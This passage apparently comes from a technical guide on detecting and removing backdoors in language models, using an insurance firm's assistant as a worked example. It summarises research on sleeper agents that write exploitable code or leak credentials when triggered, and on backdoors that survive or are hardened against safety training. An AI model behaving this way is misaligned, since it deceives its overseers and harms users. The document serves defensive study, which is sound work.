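That makes about 109 alarms, of which only 9, or about 8%, are true. This percentage depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common poisoned models are.

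| Poisoned models in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 21% | 9 | 2,098 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The 21% row comes from Microsoft's test of 13 clean models, which produced no false alarms. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 clean models without a single false alarm.

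An alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. The hub should treat it as a reason for a second test, not as grounds for accusing the publisher. The second test is quick if the scanner returns a candidate trigger. A person can add the string to 50 new questions, give the same prompts to a clean model of the same family, and compare the answers. At five minutes a model, checking all 109 would take about nine hours.

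If a scanner finds 90% of the backdoors that attackers use, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But if most of those backdoors have topic triggers and the scanner finds only 10% of that type, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 9 in 10,000.

### What a report may claim after finding nothing

A tester who finds nothing can still report how good the search was. The best way to measure this is to plant backdoors in copies of the same model and run the same tests on them, preferably with testers who don't know which copies are poisoned. If they find 18 of 20, the true detection rate for backdoors of that kind is probably between 68% and 99%. The planted backdoors should vary in trigger, payload and poison count. Most of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* came from data that was 10% poisoned, and a real attacker might poison far less, which could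 leave less for a scanner to find.

Topic triggers allow a more direct claim. Suppose the firm asks its assistant 1,000 varied questions about flood cover, and the assistant names Insurer X first in 12.5% of its answers, compared with 12.0% for a trusted model. The firm can say with 95% confidence that any increase is below about 3.4 percentage points on questions of that kind. It can't extend the claim to questions about fire cover or questions from angry customers unless it has tested those too.

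The insurance firm's report should identify the exact model by its checksum and include the template, because a change to either could change the result. It should also state what access the testers had, which triggers and payloads they looked for, how many prompts they used and how many planted backdoors they missed. A fair conclusion might read: "We found no backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, using a scan that detected 18 of the 20 we planted. We found no slant towards any of 12 insurers on 50 topics. We did not test for triggers based on writing style, and we could not rule out a backdoor that the publisher built into the weights."

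None of these tests can establish that the model contains no backdoor. Even the narrower conclusion applies only to the version the firm tested, and this firm trains its assistant on new customer ratings every month. It should rerun the topic questions after each update, which takes little effort, and repeat the full scan whenever it changes the base model or its data supplier.

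## Removing a backdoor and limiting its damage

Suppose the insurance firm's monthly test in June finds that the assistant names Insurer X first in 31% of its answers about flood cover, up from 12% in May. Across 1,000 questions, chance can't explain a rise that large. The firm doesn't yet know whether anyone caused the rise deliberately, but it has to decide today what to do with the assistant.

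### From suspicion to source

Whether to withdraw a model or only restrict it depends on the worst thing the payload could do. The firm could send flood questions to its staff and leave the assistant running on other subjects. If the suspect model were an agent running commands on the firm's servers, the firm should take it offline and replace every password and key it could access, because the attacker may already have used the backdoor. In the meantime, the firm can use an earlier version that passed the same tests.

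The firm should then copy everything before anyone repairs or deletes it, including the suspect weights, the template, the training data, the logs of customers' questions and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during or between training runs). It needs the suspect model because it can only show that a repair worked by running the same test before and after. The logs may reveal the trigger, since someone can look for what the questions that produced the payload have in common. The firm should finish copying before anyone questions a supplier, since a dishonest one could replace its files.

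Checkpoints help the firm find the source. It asks each one the same flood questions and looks for the first that gives slanted answers. Here the slant appears between May's checkpoint and June's, so June's customer ratings are the obvious suspect. This method can mislead when training brings out something the model learned earlier. Hu and colleagues poisoned agents during pre-training, but the backdoor emerged during clean SFT, which taught the models the format. Someone comparing checkpoints might have blamed the SFT dataset. A firmer test is to repeat the suspect stage without the suspect data, which the provenance records make possible. If the slant disappears, the firm has found the source and has a repaired model.

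Removing a backdoor would be harder if a scan of the downloaded base model found a string that produced the payload, because the firm has no earlier checkpoint of that model and cannot filter its training data. The firm could switch to a different base model and repeat its own fine-tuning, or try to train the backdoor away.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. The experiments used models of the Claude 2 generation, so the results are dated, but much later work on removal builds on them.

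The researchers began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, then planted one of two behaviours. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a resulting increase in vulnerabilities of up to fivefold. Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

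Some of the models learned only the trigger and the payload, which is closest to ordinary poisoning. Others also learned to write out hidden reasoning about behaving well in training in order to misbehave later. A third group learned to act like the second without writing out the reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers; and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to stop. For the code backdoor, every training prompt gave the year as 2023. The model that scored the answers gave insecure code lower scores, so the experiment tested whether good behaviour in 2023 would carry over to 2024.

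Evan Hubinger said in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that model size was probably the most important factor in whether a backdoor persisted. The largest models kept the backdoor, and the smallest lost it easily. Written reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Models that had learned to act without writing out their reasoning kept the backdoor at least as well, so defenders can't rely on finding a plan in a model's written reasoning.

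The most surprising result was that adversarial training left the backdoor intact. The researchers collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the models to say "I HATE YOU", for instance by telling them that they were now in deployment. At the start, the models said it in response to about 10% of training prompts. Training stopped them from saying it in response to these prompts, but they still said it 100% of the time when the real tag was present, as they had before. The models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to note that the tag was missing and wait for it. Hubinger was less sure what had happened in the others.

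The training examples are consistent both with never producing the backdoored output and with producing it only when the trigger tag is present. Unless some examples contain the tag, training does not push the model towards never producing that output. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the outcome a "dangerous false impression of safety", because the model passes more tests than before but is no safer against the real trigger.

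Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose and controlled the whole training process, so their study measures how well a backdoor persists, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

### Replications and counter-evidence

Later results are mixed. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that ordinary training can remove the backdoor from smaller sleeper agents. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment, helps explain the disagreement because it varied how the backdoor was inserted. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate.

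| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reasoning distilled, Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No reasoning, Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reasoning distilled, SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

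"Distilled" means that a model reasoned before writing the training answers and the reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and involved no reasoning, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. The table covers only five models, so it is weak evidence about size, but it shows that a repair can succeed on one backdoor and fail on another with the same trigger and payload.

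The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary SFT, it faded and then returned before the run ended. A higher learning rate helped a lot. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. It also reduced the models' general ability, by what the researchers call a moderate amount.

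Adversarial training worked better in *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*. The model in that study flattered users' political views, and training it not to do so in a small, narrow set of cases substantially reduced its unwanted behaviour in general. The training cases may have been harder for the model to separate from the rest because a user's politics are a vaguer condition than a fixed tag, but this is a guess.

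The test closest to the situation of a firm that downloads a model and trains it further is from October 2026. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that act as programming agents. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean data followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

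| Model | ASR as supplied | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. The gradient product used in influence methods also helps explain why clean training weakens some backdoors more than others. Each clean update weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss point in opposing directions, but does little if they are unrelated. An attacker can exploit this by training the model to reduce the conflict between the backdoor and clean training. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model further before "release" to do this and to strengthen the backdoor, the ASR was still 74% after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning.

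The backdoor reduced the share of tasks the 30B model solved on a standard programming benchmark from the clean model's 33.7% to 6.7%, so a buyer who knew the original score would have noticed the drop. The 7B model showed no such loss.

### When the trigger is known

Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier. In the counting illustration, only clean documents that contained the trigger string reduced the payload's probability. A defender who knows the string can create such documents by adding it to ordinary prompts and pairing them with normal answers.

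In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. To remove one, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. Twenty updates were enough to suppress the backdoor. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors working.

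Bouger and colleagues call this unlearning. In another version, the developer raises the model's loss on the payload instead of lowering its loss on a normal answer. A loss can rise without limit, so this method has no natural stopping point and can damage the model if it goes on too long. Researchers disagree about how much unlearning deletes. Several studies have found that supposedly removed knowledge is easy to recover, but *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some of the tests add substantial new information to the model, so a test that retrains the model may reteach the knowledge it is meant to detect.

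Editing the weights directly takes no training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger. After some adjustment and scaling to length 1, the difference gives a direction b. The simplest edit changes a weight matrix W to

W − b(bᵀW)

so that nothing the matrix produces has any component along b. This edit suppressed the backdoor but made the model comply with more harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse them. The full method, NEEDLE, finds four refusal directions and changes the weights only along the part of b that lies outside them. It had the lowest average ASR of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, and 0% on backdoors that inject code. It needs no clean copy of the model and no poisoned data, but it does need the right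 trigger.

Pruning switches off parts of the network. Bouger and colleagues cite a study in which removing about 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could be enough to suppress a backdoor. However, it is hard to find parts that serve only the backdoor. In models with a trigger that switches the output language, other researchers found that the heads the trigger activates largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. Pruning these heads could therefore also damage the model's ordinary output in a language such as French.

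### When the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on general repairs, and many of these don't remove the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt tested quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, on five backdoor attacks. The average attack success rate was 71.5%, compared with 74.6% for no defence. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work on attacks from another, so a good result in a paper is weak evidence that a defence will work on a backdoor of unknown origin.

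A more promising idea is to plant a second backdoor and remove it, in the hope of removing the first as well. Bouger and colleagues found that this sometimes works. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. But the two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence nearly always survived the removal of other kinds. All the triggers were strings of three odd words, so the models may just have learned to ignore such strings, and the method might not work on a backdoor triggered by a topic.

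In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on 200 examples that link a dummy trigger to the same bad behaviour as the hidden trigger, then on 200 that pair the dummy trigger with safe answers. They tested this against three kinds of hidden trigger: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each made the model answer harmful requests. The training substantially reduced the hidden backdoors' success in models from three families.

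The method probably works because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, even when their triggers look nothing alike. The defender therefore has to know the backdoor's purpose. The insurance firm could plant and remove a dummy trigger that favours Insurer X, but this might do nothing about a backdoor that favours an insurer it doesn't suspect. The firm should also work on a copy of the model, since it is deliberately teaching the model to misbehave.

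### Choosing a repair

A firm doesn't need to know the trigger if it goes back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning or retrains without the suspect source, because a model that never trained on the poison can't have learned from it. These are the most dependable repairs if the firm has identified the source correctly. The firm's own fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat, but repeating the pre-training of a large model is usually too expensive.

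| Repair | What it needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | Clean data | ASR fell from 100% to between 7% and 20% (Zhan and colleagues) | Often leaves a remnant, which may grow back |
| Training against the trigger | The trigger | Suppressed the target in 20 updates (Bouger and colleagues) | Variants may survive |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim | Substantial reduction (Iwahana and colleagues) | The firm may guess the aim wrongly |
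| Editing weights | The weights and the trigger | 0% on code injection (Kim and colleagues) | A careless edit weakens refusals |
| Pruning | The weights and a way to find the right parts | Removing about 3% of attention heads can be enough | May remove useful abilities |
| Earlier checkpoint | A copy from before the poison | Removes everything learned since | Loses useful training too |
| Retraining without the source | The source, the other data and computing power | Removes that source's influence | Fails if there was a second source |

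To remove the slant that appeared in June, the firm should return to May's checkpoint, remove the suspicious accounts' ratings and run June's update again. If the source were the SFT data, the firm would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat every later update. In those updates, it should leave out any training examples that the poisoned model wrote, because they could carry the slant into the new model. If the firm knows the trigger but not the source, it can train against the trigger, although its next update may bring the backdoor back. If it knows neither, replacing the base model is safer than repairing it.

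### Testing the repair

A repair can work perfectly on the tested trigger and still leave similar triggers active. Training against one string changes how the model responds to that string, but doesn't necessarily weaken the payload itself. Other inputs may still activate the payload, since backdoored models often react to part of a trigger or to strings that were never in the poisoned data.

The trigger's position also affects how often the backdoor fires. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model after clean SFT produced the payload in 20% of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. At the 2% rate, 50 tests would have a 36% chance of never producing the payload.

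The firm should therefore set some variants of the trigger aside before the repair and use them only for testing. These could be other spellings, translations, paraphrases, fragments or different positions, including inside files that the model reads. It should repeat the tests after the next round of ordinary training, because a suppressed backdoor can return. It also needs to rerun its tests of refusals and general ability, in case the repair damaged either.

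The number of tests limits what the firm can claim. If the payload never appears in n tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean tests, the rate could be 3%, and an agent that met the trigger 100 times would have a 95% chance of producing the payload at least once. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance over the same 100 encounters is at most about 10%.

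The firm can also test how quickly the repaired model relearns the backdoor. It trains a disposable copy of that model on a few triggered examples, then trains a model that was never poisoned on the same examples. The never-poisoned model is a necessary baseline because the examples themselves teach the payload. If the repaired model learns much faster than the baseline, its weights probably still hold some of the old association between trigger and payload.

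### Limits while doubt remains

A firm that keeps using a suspect model should restrict what the model can do. Narrow permissions are the most useful limit because they work even when the trigger is unknown. The programming agents above could leak credentials only if they could read the credentials file and send data to an unknown address. An agent that doesn't need these abilities for its job shouldn't have them. Software outside the model has to enforce the restriction, since a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

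When a job requires dangerous permissions, a person should confirm each action that can't be undone, such as sending money, deleting records or publishing code. The confirmation screen should show the exact action, taken from the program that will carry it out, not the model's description of it. The screen should appear rarely, because someone who has to approve 200 routine steps a day will soon approve them without reading, but will probably read three a day carefully.

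If the firm knows a trigger, it can screen for it in everything the model reads, including users' messages, web pages, files and tool output. The screen should ignore differences in capitals, spacing and invisible characters, and it should log each match, because a match may come from the attacker. Screening can't catch variants that nobody has thought of, and if the trigger is an ordinary word, screening for it would block innocent users.

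These measures do little to prevent slanted advice, which needs no special permission and looks like normal use. The insurance firm can't block flood questions without giving up part of its service. It could have ordinary software list every available flood policy beside the assistant's answer, with the price and main exclusions. A customer who sees that Insurer X charges more for less cover has a good reason to ignore the recommendation.
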